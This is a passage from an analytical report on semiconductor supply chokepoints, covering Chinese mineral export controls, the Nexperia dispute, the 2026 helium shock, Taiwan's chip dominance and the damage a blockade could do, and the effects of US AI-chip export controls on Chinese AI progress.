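| Rare earths | China, over 90% | Years | Vary by buyer | China | Machines and parts run short |
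| Transformers | Many countries | 4 to 5 years' wait | Small | None alone | New sites open later |

The times and stocks marked "probably" are rough judgements, since companies seldom publish these figures. TSMC's control of logic wafers meets the tests about as clearly as ASML's control of EUV.

### China's mineral controls

China has tightened its export controls on critical minerals in stages. It restricted exports of gallium and germanium from August 2023 and added antimony, which is used in flame retardants and ammunition, in 2024. In December 2024, after Washington widened its restrictions on chip technology, China banned exports of all three to the United States. It put seven rare earths under export controls in April 2025 and broadened the rare-earth rules that October.

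Gallium prices spiked after August 2023 and buyers rushed to find other sources, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025). Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025) reports that China's export ban caused shortages for some American buyers and that some companies brought shipments in through third countries. These shipments kept the companies supplied but left them dependent on Chinese metal. AI chip output does not seem to have suffered, since sales of computing power kept growing rapidly throughout.

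The controls still worked by Drezner's definition. According to The Straits Times, they helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war. China suspended the ban for a year after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea that October.

On 24 November 2026, China extended the suspension of its ban on critical mineral exports from 27 November to 27 January 2027. The pause on the broader rare-earth controls ends on 10 January, along with the trade truce. In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund stresses that China has not dismantled its controls. Exporters still need licences, and Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that the ban on sales to American military users remains in force.

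Short extensions let China restore the ban with almost no notice. Days before the extension, the US tightened limits on China's access to AI chips through overseas data centres, and China warned of countermeasures. BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* (2026) adds that it was unclear whether China would also ease its rare-earth restrictions on Japan, where the film and photoresist makers are based.

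### Nexperia

The dispute over Nexperia did more immediate damage, although the company makes no advanced chips. Nexperia is a Dutch manufacturer of simple components that carmakers use in large numbers. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it in 2018. In late September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, citing national security, and a court suspended its Chinese chief executive. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant.

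Honda had to stop making some cars within weeks, and Mercedes-Benz looked for alternatives, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. China lifted the block after the Trump–Xi meeting, and the Dutch government gave up control in November 2025 as a goodwill gesture.

Supplies did not return to normal, because each half of the company could still cut off the other. Citing unpaid bills, the European side stopped shipping wafers to the Chinese plant that turned them into finished products. Evertiq's *Wingtech sues Nexperia leadership* (2026) describes how both sides then built substitutes. The Chinese unit announced by March 2026 that it was making its own chips on larger wafers, while the Dutch headquarters expanded its factories outside China. In May, the headquarters still expected deliveries to return to normal only gradually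 during the year.

Wingtech and Nexperia are also suing each other. Wingtech is demanding 8 billion yuan, about €1 billion, from Nexperia and three of its managers in China. Nexperia wants $2 billion from Wingtech and three others for allegedly building a rival supply chain there (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). Wingtech reported a loss of 406 million yuan for the first half of 2026, after a profit of 474 million a year earlier, and blamed the halt in wafer supplies (Global Times, 2026, *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia*). In November a Dutch court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China, but Wingtech insists that the ruling has no force there (Global Times, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*).

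A shortage of cheap parts can therefore halt production of expensive products if buyers hold little stock and need time to approve a replacement. AI servers also contain many simple components, though none of these accounts describes a server maker running out of them.

### The helium shock of 2026

War disrupted the helium supply, though no government was trying to deprive chipmakers of it. Iranian strikes hit Qatar's gas complex at Ras Laffan on 28 February 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and QatarEnergy halted production two days later. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz also blocked exports.

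Helium prices rose at once. Tom's Hardware put the increase at 40% to 100%. Hindustan Times' *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI* reported that bidding for short-term cargoes had more than doubled the price. Airgas, an American supplier, told one customer to expect no more than half its usual monthly amount and added a surcharge.

Qatar estimated that the damage itself had cut its annual exports by 14% and might take five years to repair. That is only about 5% of world production (0.14 × 63 ÷ 190), so most of the lost supply could return once production resumed and ships could pass the strait again.

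Taiwan looked most exposed to the helium disruption. It bought nearly 88% of its rare gases, the group that includes helium, from Qatar in 2025, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*. In early November, after 36 weeks of disruption, about 30% of the world's helium supply was still cut off, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). Yet Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Marketplace that she had not heard of any company shutting a plant. TSMC had raised its sales forecast in October.

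To get through that period on stocks alone, Taiwanese chipmakers would have needed about 32 weeks of normal consumption in storage (36 × 0.88). In March, chipmakers' stocks were expected to last only weeks, so they must have found other suppliers. *Helium shock threatens advanced chipmaking as Asia shifts dependence to the US* (Yu, 2026) describes a broad move from Qatari to American helium. Chipmakers could probably outbid other users, since helium is a tiny part of the cost of an advanced chip. The shortage affected smaller firms more. Polar Semiconductor in Minnesota said one of its three suppliers had restricted deliveries.

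### Do threatened buyers adapt?

The main objection to relying on chokepoints, which Farrell and Newman themselves raise, is that the more a government uses one, the more reason others have to find a way around it. Before the First World War, Britain dominated the world's undersea telegraph cables, and Germany responded by developing wireless. When the United States cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018, China reconsidered its reliance on foreign chips. ASML's annual report now lists competitors "driven by the ambition of self-sufficiency" among the company's risks.

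China's work on lithography is the most important recent evidence. *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a state-owned company in Shanghai had begun mass-producing immersion DUV machines by July 2026, with about five planned for that year and 20 for 2027. China also has a prototype EUV machine, which former ASML engineers helped build partly from used components. *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* (Jacobs) cites a Reuters report that the prototype produces EUV light but has made no working chips. The official target for chips is 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

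But adaptation is slow when the technology is hard. Low and colleagues used ASML's history to forecast that Chinese machines would be in large-scale commercial use in the mid-2030s for immersion DUV and the late 2030s for EUV. The reported production in Shanghai suggests the DUV date may be too late, but those machines still need testing and remain far behind ASML's. Even 20 a year would be less than half the roughly 45 DUV machines China imported annually from 2021 to 2024.

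Optics and light sources are further obstacles to China's production of EUV machines. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, told The Korea Herald in *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* that a one-off demonstration is possible but high-volume production within a decade is unlikely. A Chinese start-up's prototype light source produces 15 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. That is 3% of the 500 watts in ASML's machines.

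Gallium is not comparably hard to produce, yet China's share of primary production was 99% in both 2024 and 2025. In November 2025 Tom's Hardware expected none of the Western refining projects to reach a useful scale within a year. Price is probably one reason, because a new refinery outside China has to stay in business after Chinese exports resume, and every suspension of the ban makes that harder. Buyers also go back to relying on a few suppliers when supply isn't under threat. Taiwan's dependence on Qatar for rare gases rose from 46% to 88% in the four years before the war. *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026) reports as its main finding that this shift has created a new dependence.

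Allies may adapt differently, by refusing to take part. Farrell and Newman thought American power over networks would erode fastest if European governments decided that Washington was abusing it, because those governments control important hubs or could build their own. In lithography, American power depends on Dutch cooperation, and the Dutch bear much of the cost of restrictions. Customers in China provided 36.1% of ASML's sales in 2024 and 29.1% in 2025.

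## What would the world lose if Taiwan stopped making chips?

Most of TSMC's factories are in Taiwan, a self-governing democracy that China claims and has not ruled out taking by force. The island also has strong earthquakes. A war, a blockade or a natural disaster could therefore stop the supply of chips even if nobody intended to withhold them.

### Where the 92% figure comes from

Politicians and journalists often say that Taiwan makes 92% of the world's most advanced chips. The figure comes from *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (Varas, Varadarajan et al., 2021), a study by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip industry's trade body. The study used a database of factories to work out where the world's wafer capacity was located in 2019.

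| Type of chip | Share of world capacity | Taiwan's share of that type |
|---|---|---|
| Logic, below 10 nanometres | 2% | 92% |
| Logic, 10 to 22 nanometres | 8% | 28% |
| Logic, 28 to 45 nanometres | 9% | 47% |
| Logic, above 45 nanometres | 22% | 31% |
| Memory | 33% | 11% |
| Analogue, sensors and other | 26% | 3% |
| All chips | 100% | 20% |

The 92% is Taiwan's share of installed capacity in one year for logic chips below 10 nanometres, which took up 2% of the world's wafer capacity. South Korea had the other 8%. Taiwan's share would probably have been lower if Varas and colleagues had included 10-nanometre factories in this class. Their cutoff excludes Intel, which they named as one of only three firms able to make logic chips at 10 nanometres or below.

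Other writers have since used the 92% figure for different measures. *Semiconductors and Taiwan's "Silicon Shield"*, from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, gives it as TSMC's share of the most advanced chips that American companies design. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that Taiwan makes 97% of high-end chips. Mickle's *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored* says that slightly overstates industry estimates.

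### Taiwan's share now

Most later estimates are well below 92%. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024), an update of the same study, put Taiwan at 69% of capacity below 10 nanometres in 2022 and South Korea at 31%. The 23-point fall in three years is so large that a different way of counting factories may explain part of it. Bloomberg Economics (2026) uses 62% for cutting-edge logic and 31% for less advanced chips, based on 2024 capacity.

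The market research firm TrendForce uses different cutoffs for advanced chips. Taipei Times (2023) reported its estimate that Taiwan had 80% of the market for contract manufacturing at 7, 5 and 3 nanometres. Evertiq's *Taiwan’s foundry capacity share projected to decline to 41%* reports TrendForce's figures for a wider class, 16 nanometres and newer, as 68% in 2023 and a projected 60% by 2027. Sixty to eighty percent is a fair summary of Taiwan's recent share of advanced logic.

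Production at the newest nodes is more concentrated. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) describes TSMC as dominating 3-nanometre capacity. At 2 nanometres, Intel and Samsung both had products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), while TechInsights expected TSMC's first in the third quarter. But launching first is weak evidence of production volume. DRAMeXchange reported that TSMC took 72.5% of contract manufacturers' revenue in the second quarter and that its 5- and 3-nanometre lines were full. That share depends on how the market is defined, and Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, expected TSMC to have 44% of a broader market.

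AI depends on Taiwan more than any of these averages suggest, because TSMC makes the leading chips for Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Packaging adds to the dependence. Varadarajan and colleagues estimate that Taiwan and mainland China have nearly 60% of the world's assembly, testing and packaging capacity, but more than half of that market is conventional packaging, which AI chips can't use. In October 2025 Nvidia's chief executive went to Arizona to celebrate the first Nvidia AI chip made in the United States, but Mickle notes that the chip then had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

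### Estimates of the damage

Before the AI boom, Varas and colleagues estimated that a one-year halt at Taiwan's contract chip manufacturers would cost those manufacturers $42 billion in revenue and makers of electronic devices $490 billion. They also estimated that the rest of the world would need at least three years and $350 billion to replace the factories if the loss were permanent.

Later studies look at whole economies. Rhodium Group, a research firm that specialises in China, estimated in 2022 that a conflict would put well over $2 trillion of economic activity at risk. According to Fox Business' *Blockade of Taiwan by China could cost world economy over $2 trillion*, the estimate assumes a blockade, and Rhodium called it conservative and partial. The figure measures activity at risk rather than lost output.

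Bloomberg Economics has published the most detailed model. It covers two severe scenarios, each lasting a year:

| | Blockade | War between the US and China |
|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions** | | |
| Fall in output of phones and other advanced electronics | 60% | 75% outside China |
| Fall in output of cars and other users of older chips | 30% | 65% outside China |
| Trade between the US and China | 50% tariffs | Stops |
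| Tariffs between China and American allies | 25% | 50% |
| **First-year loss of GDP** | | |
| Taiwan | 12.5% | 40% (assumed) |
| China | 8.9% | 11% |
| United States | 3.2% | 6.6% |
| World | 5.3% | 9.6%, or $10.6 trillion |

In a war, South Korea would lose 23% and Japan 14.7%, because both depend on the electronics supply chain and fighting would severely disrupt their shipping.

The most important assumption is that a factory's output falls in proportion to its chip supply. Industries that use chips directly produce about 5.3% of the world's value added. If their output fell by 30% to 60%, the direct loss in a blockade would be 1.6% to 3.2% of world output. The rest of the total loss, which is also 5.3%, comes from suppliers losing orders, falling financial markets and higher tariffs.

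The assumption that production falls in proportion to chip supply could be wrong in either direction. Firms could use up stocks or save scarce chips for their most valuable products, which would reduce the loss. But a car that lacks one chip can't leave the factory, so a 30% shortage could stop more than 30% of production. Bloomberg Economics calculates that if every industry that depends on chips stopped completely, a war would cost the world more than 15% of its GDP.

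The US chip industry's own estimate of America's loss is more than three times as high as Bloomberg's for a blockade. Mickle reports that McKinsey, in a confidential study the Semiconductor Industry Association commissioned in 2022, concluded that losing Taiwan's chips would cut American economic output by 11% and Chinese output by 16%. McKinsey expected many of the largest American technology companies to keep going for several months on the chips they had, while Bloomberg expects inventories to run out within weeks.

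Such a wide gap is a reason to treat all these figures as rough. An earlier version of Bloomberg's model also produced the $10 trillion figure, which The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan* reprinted, so its reappearance in 2026 isn't independent confirmation. Stimson Center's *Would Anyone “Win” a Taiwan Conflict?* calls such estimates inherently speculative and quotes Rhodium's warning that crucial data on chip supply chains isn't public. CSIS's *Scared Strait* argues that financial markets would react first and hardest, and that the wider economy would suffer comparable damage only in a blockade, fighting or something similar. Bloomberg also concedes that its model may understate a crash, since share prices depend so heavily on hopes for AI.

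Bloomberg assumed a year-long blockade to make its scenarios comparable, but expects a real one to end much sooner. If the factories survived but had stood idle, exports could take months to restart.

Earthquakes have so far done much less damage. In September 1999 a strong one cut power to the Hsinchu Science Park, the centre of Taiwan's chip industry, for six days. Memory prices tripled, and the shares of IBM, Intel and two other large American electronics companies fell by 18% to 40% in a month. The world depends much more on Taiwan now, but other countries would help it recover from an earthquake, and ships could still leave its ports.

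### AI compute without new chips

If Taiwan stopped making chips, compute would stop growing, but the world's AI models would keep running. A data centre, unlike a car factory, doesn't need a steady supply of new chips.

On the current sales trend, the world will have about 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. Suppose Taiwan stopped making and packaging chips at that moment. Epoch AI puts packaging about eight weeks before a chip ships, so chips that had already left the packaging lines, and left Taiwan, could supply buyers for up to eight weeks. By then sales should be running at about 0.73 million H100-equivalents a week, which would add about 6 million. After that, old chips would gradually fail. If 5% failed each year, the stock would develop as follows, in millions of H100-equivalents:

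| End of year | Sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year | Taiwan stops, no chips fail | Taiwan stops, 5% fail each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2027 | 100 | 46 | 44 |
| 2028 | 260 | 46 | 42 |
| 2029 | 650 | 46 | 39 |

After three years the world would have about a fifteenth of the compute it would otherwise have had. The 5% is only an illustration, and the result hardly depends on it, because most of the loss comes from chips that were never made. Factories outside Taiwan matter more. If Samsung, Intel and TSMC's plants abroad could supply a tenth of the new chips the trend implies, and firms outside Taiwan could package them, the stock would reach about 107 million by the end of 2029, before failures, which is still only a sixth of the trend's 650 million.

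Short stoppages would do much less harm. If production stopped for six days, as it did in 1999, the world would lose about 0.6 million H100-equivalents, or 1% of the sales expected in 2027. If it stopped for six months, the world would lose nearly 40% of those sales. TSMC could not easily make up the loss afterwards, because its advanced lines already run at full capacity.

The largest training runs could keep growing for a while even if the world's stock of chips did not. Epoch AI thought a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030. That run would need only 3% of the stock on the current trend, but nearly half of a frozen stock. A developer could then do it only by taking chips away from users and experiments, so they would be the first to lose out. Rents for existing machines would rise sharply, and companies that already owned large data centres would gain an advantage over everyone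 else.

Once developers had no more chips to move, progress would have to come from algorithms and data. If efficiency kept improving threefold a year while training compute stayed flat, progress would be 59% slower than if compute also grew fivefold a year. If new algorithms depend on a growing number of experiments, as Whitfill and colleagues assumed in their forecast, progress would gradually slow much further.

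### The silicon shield

Some people in Taiwan and Washington think the factories act as a "silicon shield": China depends so heavily on Taiwanese chips that the damage a war would do to China would deter its leaders from attacking. At the time of the Stimson Center's study, TSMC filled 70% of China's chip shortfall. By the same argument, dependence on Taiwanese chips gives the United States a reason to defend Taiwan. Mickle writes that Washington used to see its commitment to Taiwan as a matter of geopolitics and democracy, and as good for Taiwan but risky for the United States. He writes that it now also sees Taiwan as critical to the American economy.

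The estimates give the argument some support, because in all of them China loses a larger share of its output than the United States does. American chip executives reasoned similarly in 2021. When officials gave them a classified briefing about the danger, they asked why China's leader, Xi Jinping, would take Taiwan if it would damage China's economy. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told them Russia had shown that countries would seize territory even if it damaged their economies.

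Every Chinese leader since Mao Zedong has made unification with Taiwan a central goal, according to Bloomberg Economics, while Taiwan's government picked semiconductors as a priority industry only in 1974. China therefore wants Taiwan for reasons other than chips, though it may still weigh the economic damage a war would cause. Bloomberg thinks Beijing probably still regards an all-out attack as too risky, largely because American forces might defeat it and a failed invasion would be catastrophic for the Communist Party. Economic damage is one deterrent among several, and nobody can say how much it adds.

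The loss of chips may account for less of China's losses in a war than the totals suggest. Bloomberg assumes that China would keep its own chips at home, so China's chip-using industries would lose 30% of their output, compared with 65% to 75% elsewhere. Much of the remaining damage would come from lost trade, which China would suffer even if Taiwan had no chip factories. China also has less to lose because the United States already restricts sales of the most advanced chips to it.

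Another weakness in the argument that chips would draw in defenders is that the factories might not survive the defence. Bloomberg expects China would begin with strikes and cyberattacks. Many military targets are close to economic centres, the factories could lose power and water, and engineers might refuse to work under siege. American intervention would probably lengthen the fighting. Taiwan's chips therefore give Washington a strong reason to prevent a war, but less reason to join one that has already stopped production.

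### Keeping the newest processes at home

If the shield works, every advanced factory that TSMC builds abroad could weaken it, because the United States would have less to lose. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* reports that the Trump administration wants domestic factories to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips by the end of Trump's term. Mickle instead describes the commerce secretary's goal as moving 40% of Taiwan's chip manufacturing to the United States. In February 2026, Taiwan called a 40% shift of capacity "impossible".

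Taiwan's government has an unofficial rule that TSMC must introduce its most advanced technology on the island first, Mickle reports. Tung (2026), Taiwan's representative in Singapore, defends the practice in *Taiwan at the Core*. He writes that TSMC always begins volume production of a new process in Taiwan and deliberately keeps its overseas factories one to two generations behind. He says TSMC scheduled 2-nanometre production in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung for late 2025, and he doesn't expect it in Arizona until around 2030. TSMC also keeps its main research centre in Taiwan, with nearly 7,000 staff expected.

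Taiwan's economics ministry estimated in January 2026 that the island would have 85% of TSMC's advanced capacity in 2030 and 80% in 2036, with the rest in the United States. Tung also cites two forecasts of Taiwan's share of the world's advanced capacity: 61% in 2029 from a Taiwanese research institute, for 6 nanometres and below, and 56% in 2030 from TrendForce. If all these figures described the same kind of factory, TSMC would have only about 65% to 70% of the world's advanced capacity by then, well below the 90% that Epoch AI estimates today. Either TSMC's rivals will greatly increase their share, or the forecasts define advanced capacity differently.

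The ministry's estimate may already be out of date. It allowed for $165 billion of investment in Arizona, but in July 2026 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) announced a total of $265 billion. The Stimson Center still argues that American factories are unlikely to reduce Taiwan's strategic advantages much, because demand is growing and most advanced chips will still come from Taiwan. Tung adds that the overseas plants depend on methods that TSMC develops in Taiwan. He has an interest in saying so, but the packaging of Arizona's chips clearly shows that the dependence continues.

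Being hard to replace protects Taiwan, but TSMC's customers would be safer with factories in several countries.

### Threatening to disable the factories

In *Broken Nest* (2021), an article in the US Army War College's journal, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed a more drastic deterrent, in which Taiwan would threaten to make its own chip factories unusable if China invaded, so that China could not expect to capture them in working order.

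Such a threat may add little deterrence, because an invader would struggle to run the factories anyway. The factories need imported chemicals, engineers willing to work, and spare parts and servicing from ASML and other foreign suppliers. Bloomberg Economics notes that even if Taiwan came under Chinese control peacefully, Washington might extend its export controls to the island. And if China's leaders want Taiwan for the sake of unification, losing the factories may not change their minds.

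The threat to destroy the chip factories is also hard to make credible. If Taiwan carried it out during an invasion, it would lose its most valuable industry and hurt the countries it was asking for help, which would need years to replace the lost production. The threat would be of little use against a blockade, because China could leave the factories alone and wait for Taiwan to run out of fuel and materials.

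## Have export controls on chips held back AI in China?

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to cut China off from advanced AI chips. These export controls are the nearest thing to a real test of whether compute limits AI progress. The results are hard to interpret because some restricted chips still reach China, the US government has loosened and tightened the controls several times, and nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without them.

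### The rules since 2022

*Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, summarises the early rules. In October 2022 BIS began to require licences for selling China advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The rule also covered chips that foreign companies, including TSMC, make with American technology. In October 2023 BIS changed the performance limits, added more machines and extended the chip rules to more countries, to stop buyers getting round them. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

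BIS justified the controls by citing military modernisation, weapons design and mass surveillance. The controls could therefore slow commercial AI in China without limiting those uses, or limit those uses without slowing commercial AI.

In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, but in July it said it would allow them again. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to China if the government received a 25% cut, according to JD Supra. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Exporters must certify that the sales won't delay American orders, and they can ship at most half as many of a given chip to China as to customers in the United States.

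Few H200s reached mainland China, mainly because Beijing held them back. Deliveries were still negligible in July (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). The first chips arrived in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*), but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for China's permission to enter (cited in Financial Express, 2026, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*). On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them, after selling $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in a single quarter (The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*).

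Two days later a new rule on rented computing came into force. Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips in Malaysia, Singapore and other countries, apparently legally. Now anyone supplying chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know that it gives Chinese companies significant computing power (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The limit is 12 million points of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores about 15,800 (1,979 × 8), so the limit is roughly 750 H100s. Data centres that were already over it have 90 days to get a licence.

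### How much compute China has

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total, which implies a total of around 2 million. Google alone owns about 5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*.

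Customs records suggest that smuggling was extensive. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Such mismatches can have innocent explanations, but a $3.2 billion gap is hard to explain by clerical error.

The smuggling figures leave out rented compute, which is much harder to estimate. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that China rents between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The top of that range is implausible. A gigawatt of compute, which supports about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, rents for at least $10 billion a year, so 9 million would cost at least $75 billion a year. China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, although some belong to groups with large profits from other businesses.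 Even the low estimate would add a third to the chips China has at home.

The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rental rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion of revenue in a year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). At $50 billion a gigawatt, that would pay for about 1.1 to 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The forecast may include sales unrelated to Chinese customers, since the rule also requires licences for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Even so, it suggests that China's AI companies were about to get more compute from foreign data centres than from Huawei. Nvidia expects to lose no revenue, because other customers are waiting for the chips.

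### Huawei and its imported memory

Huawei makes China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 of them in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 4.5 million and 5.9 million chips for Nvidia. Each Nvidia chip is also far more powerful. Measured in H100-equivalents, projected output for 2026 is about 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much compute.

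The logic dies in Huawei's best chip of 2025, the 910C, came from TSMC, and the memory came from Samsung and SK Hynix. Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before American controls on it began, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. The timetable of the controls helped them, because the December 2024 rule took effect on the 2nd but exporters didn't have to comply with its memory provisions until the 31st. Epoch AI reported that Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers that month.

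The stockpile should run out in 2026, and Huawei has already started to design around the shortage:

| Huawei's expected output in 2026 | Memory | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Two thirds of the chips with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) still depend on foreign supplies. The 950PR does not use HBM, and Huawei sells it for prefill, which depends less on memory speed than decoding does.

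China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is expanding quickly. SemiAnalysis estimates that it used 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and will use 100,000 a month in 2028. Yet Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output would reach about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's. Nvidia would then have about 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei, down from 73 times in 2026, but its chips would do nine times as much calculation per gigabyte as Huawei's, up from nearly three times. The memory shortage would still limit Huawei slightly more than its weaker logic dies.

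Export controls on chipmaking machines limit Huawei's chips because SMIC, the Chinese contract manufacturer that makes their dies, can't buy EUV machines. SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process Nvidia uses for Rubin. Huawei can compensate by putting more dies in each package and linking thousands of chips together, but both make production harder. Smuggling can get around the controls on finished chips, but the lack of EUV machines affects every wafer SMIC makes.

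### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most of the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese. In 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about four months behind the best models overall. The UK AI Security Institute puts the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks. Alvin Graylin, a critic of American policy, says in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the gap between the two countries has narrowed from 12–14 months to two or three, although Washington was tightening its controls for most of that time.

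These figures compare only released models, so they understate the gap if American companies have better unreleased models than Chinese companies do. The measured gap also depends on the test. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the best American model it tested solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

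A gap of a few months may look like proof that the controls failed. But AI improves so quickly that even a large shortage of compute produces a fairly short delay. If two developers use equally good algorithms, the one with less compute is behind by:

lag in years = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, or 50-fold on the higher estimate of efficiency gains, the formula gives these lags:

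| Compute disadvantage | Ratio | Lag at 15-fold growth | Lag at 50-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms pay 60% more for compute | 1.6 | 2 months | 1 month |
| The two countries' shares since 2022 | 7 | 9 months | 6 months |
| Output of Huawei and Nvidia, 2026 | 25 | 14 months | 10 months |
| The same in 2028, with only Chinese HBM | 100 | 20 months | 14 months |

The last two rows compare a year's production, so the gap would approach those figures only as the chips China already owns became a small part of the total. The formula also assumes that companies in both countries use the same share of their chips for the largest training runs.

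At a ratio of seven, Chinese models should be six to nine months behind. Published estimates of the lag are mostly a little shorter, at two to seven months. They are compatible with compute mattering a great deal, if something else shortens the lag by a few months.

### Chips or money?

The controls may have caused only part of the seven-to-one ratio. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, tentatively estimates that compute costs Chinese companies 60% more than it would without the controls. It also cites reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American companies on AI chips in 2025. A quarter of the money at 1.6 times the price buys about a sixth of the compute. Without the higher price, the same money would buy a quarter of the compute, so on these numbers the controls directly account for only one or two months of the lag.

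Chinese companies may be spending less on AI because they can't buy the chips they want, and some of their leaders have complained about the shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, complained that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. Executives who want more chips have reason to stress the shortage, but Nvidia's sales of $2.4 billion to Chinese companies in one quarter show that at least some of them had money to spend.

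Benchmarks can miss the kind of shortage Lin complains about, because a company short of chips can still finish one large training run and then have little capacity left for experiments or for its users. Graylin reports that ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has more than 100 million daily users. But he also says that the latest Chinese models cost about a tenth as much to use as American ones, and a company desperately short of chips would probably charge more. Smaller models and fierce competition probably explain much of the low price.

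Releasing a model's weights also moves some of the computing needed to run it to other countries. When an American company downloads a Chinese model and runs it on its own servers, its use of the model takes up no chips in China. The worldwide popularity of Chinese models is therefore poor evidence that China has enough compute.

Domestic chips help more with inference than with training. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction* finds that Chinese chips are real competition for Nvidia's in inference but fall short of them in training. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia because it couldn't complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site. Huawei's chips can still help research indirectly, because each one that serves users can free an Nvidia chip for training.

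### Why hasn't the gap widened?

Supporters of the controls reply that the effects are delayed. AI chips last for years, so companies kept using the ones they had bought before each rule. The AI Futures Project attributes DeepSeek's success partly to a large purchase just before the controls tightened. Huawei relied on its memory stockpile until 2026, and rented chips were available until November. If this explanation is right, the gap between American and Chinese models should widen in 2027 and 2028. The narrowing that Graylin describes does not refute this explanation, because China's supply had not yet been severely restricted.

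Another explanation is that Chinese developers need less compute, because they are efficient or because they learn from American models. The two sides agree on some of this. The AI Futures Project thinks that new algorithms leak so fast that no company or country can keep a large lead in them. Graylin doubts that copying explains most Chinese progress, since researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers. He adds that laboratories everywhere train on each other's outputs, and that the American company Cursor built a coding model on the Chinese Kimi K2.5.

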